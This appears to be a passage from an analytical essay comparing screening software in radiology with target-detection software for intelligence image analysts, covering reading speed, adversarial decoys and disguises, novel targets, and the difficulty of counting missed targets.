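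Slower reading also means fewer images read. In the lung CT study by Matsumoto and colleagues, readers found slightly more of the important nodules with second reading than with concurrent reading, but took 59% longer. A hospital with a fixed number of scans might choose second reading for its higher sensitivity. Analysts with more images than they can open could read 59% more with concurrent reading. If the extra images were as likely to contain targets as the others, the analysts would find about 50% more targets. The gain would be smaller if the software ranked the images well, because the extra ones would come from further down the list.

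Opponents can also deliberately change the software's error rates. If a new disguise cut the number of target images among the first 1,000 from 60 to 20, the analysts in the example would find 16 targets, compared with 24 if they chose the images themselves. Testing the software on last year's images would not reveal the problem.

Decoys could also do harm by adding false marks, which would make the software less reliable. The Israeli analysts found fewer real targets when they knew that most marks were false, so an opponent might hide a real vehicle better by making analysts distrust the software than by disguising the vehicle.

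In mammography, readers and software often miss the same faint tumours, which limits the value of an independent human search. Deception could change that overlap, because camouflage that fools people may not fool software that analyses radar images, and a disguise that fools the software may be obvious to a person. A human search would be especially valuable against such a disguise, but the software probably would not have flagged the image, so nobody would have had a reason to open it.

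Software can also miss new types of target, such as a vehicle that did not exist when developers trained the software. Radiologists can know in advance that PowerLook ignores calcifications, but an analyst may have no warning of this kind of gap. NGA now wants its software to find anomalies as well as known objects, and Whitworth has said that he worries about the threats his analysts might miss (Defense One, *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, 2025).

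Analysts also don't know how many targets there are to find, whereas cancer screening programmes can estimate how common cancer is, and therefore what share of cancers their software discards. Without an estimate of the total, a low rate of misses among the unopened images is hard to interpret, as the chest X-ray studies showed.

Finally, intelligence work has no counterpart to the interval cancer. A launcher that software misses may move away and never be noticed. Agencies will learn of some misses from later images, other sources or an attack, but those misses are unlikely to be typical. Reading a random sample of unopened images would help, as it would in screening, but the auditor would also miss any target disguised well enough. Tests with vehicles parked in known places, like those in See and colleagues' images, give a true count of misses, but only for the disguises the testers think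 to try.
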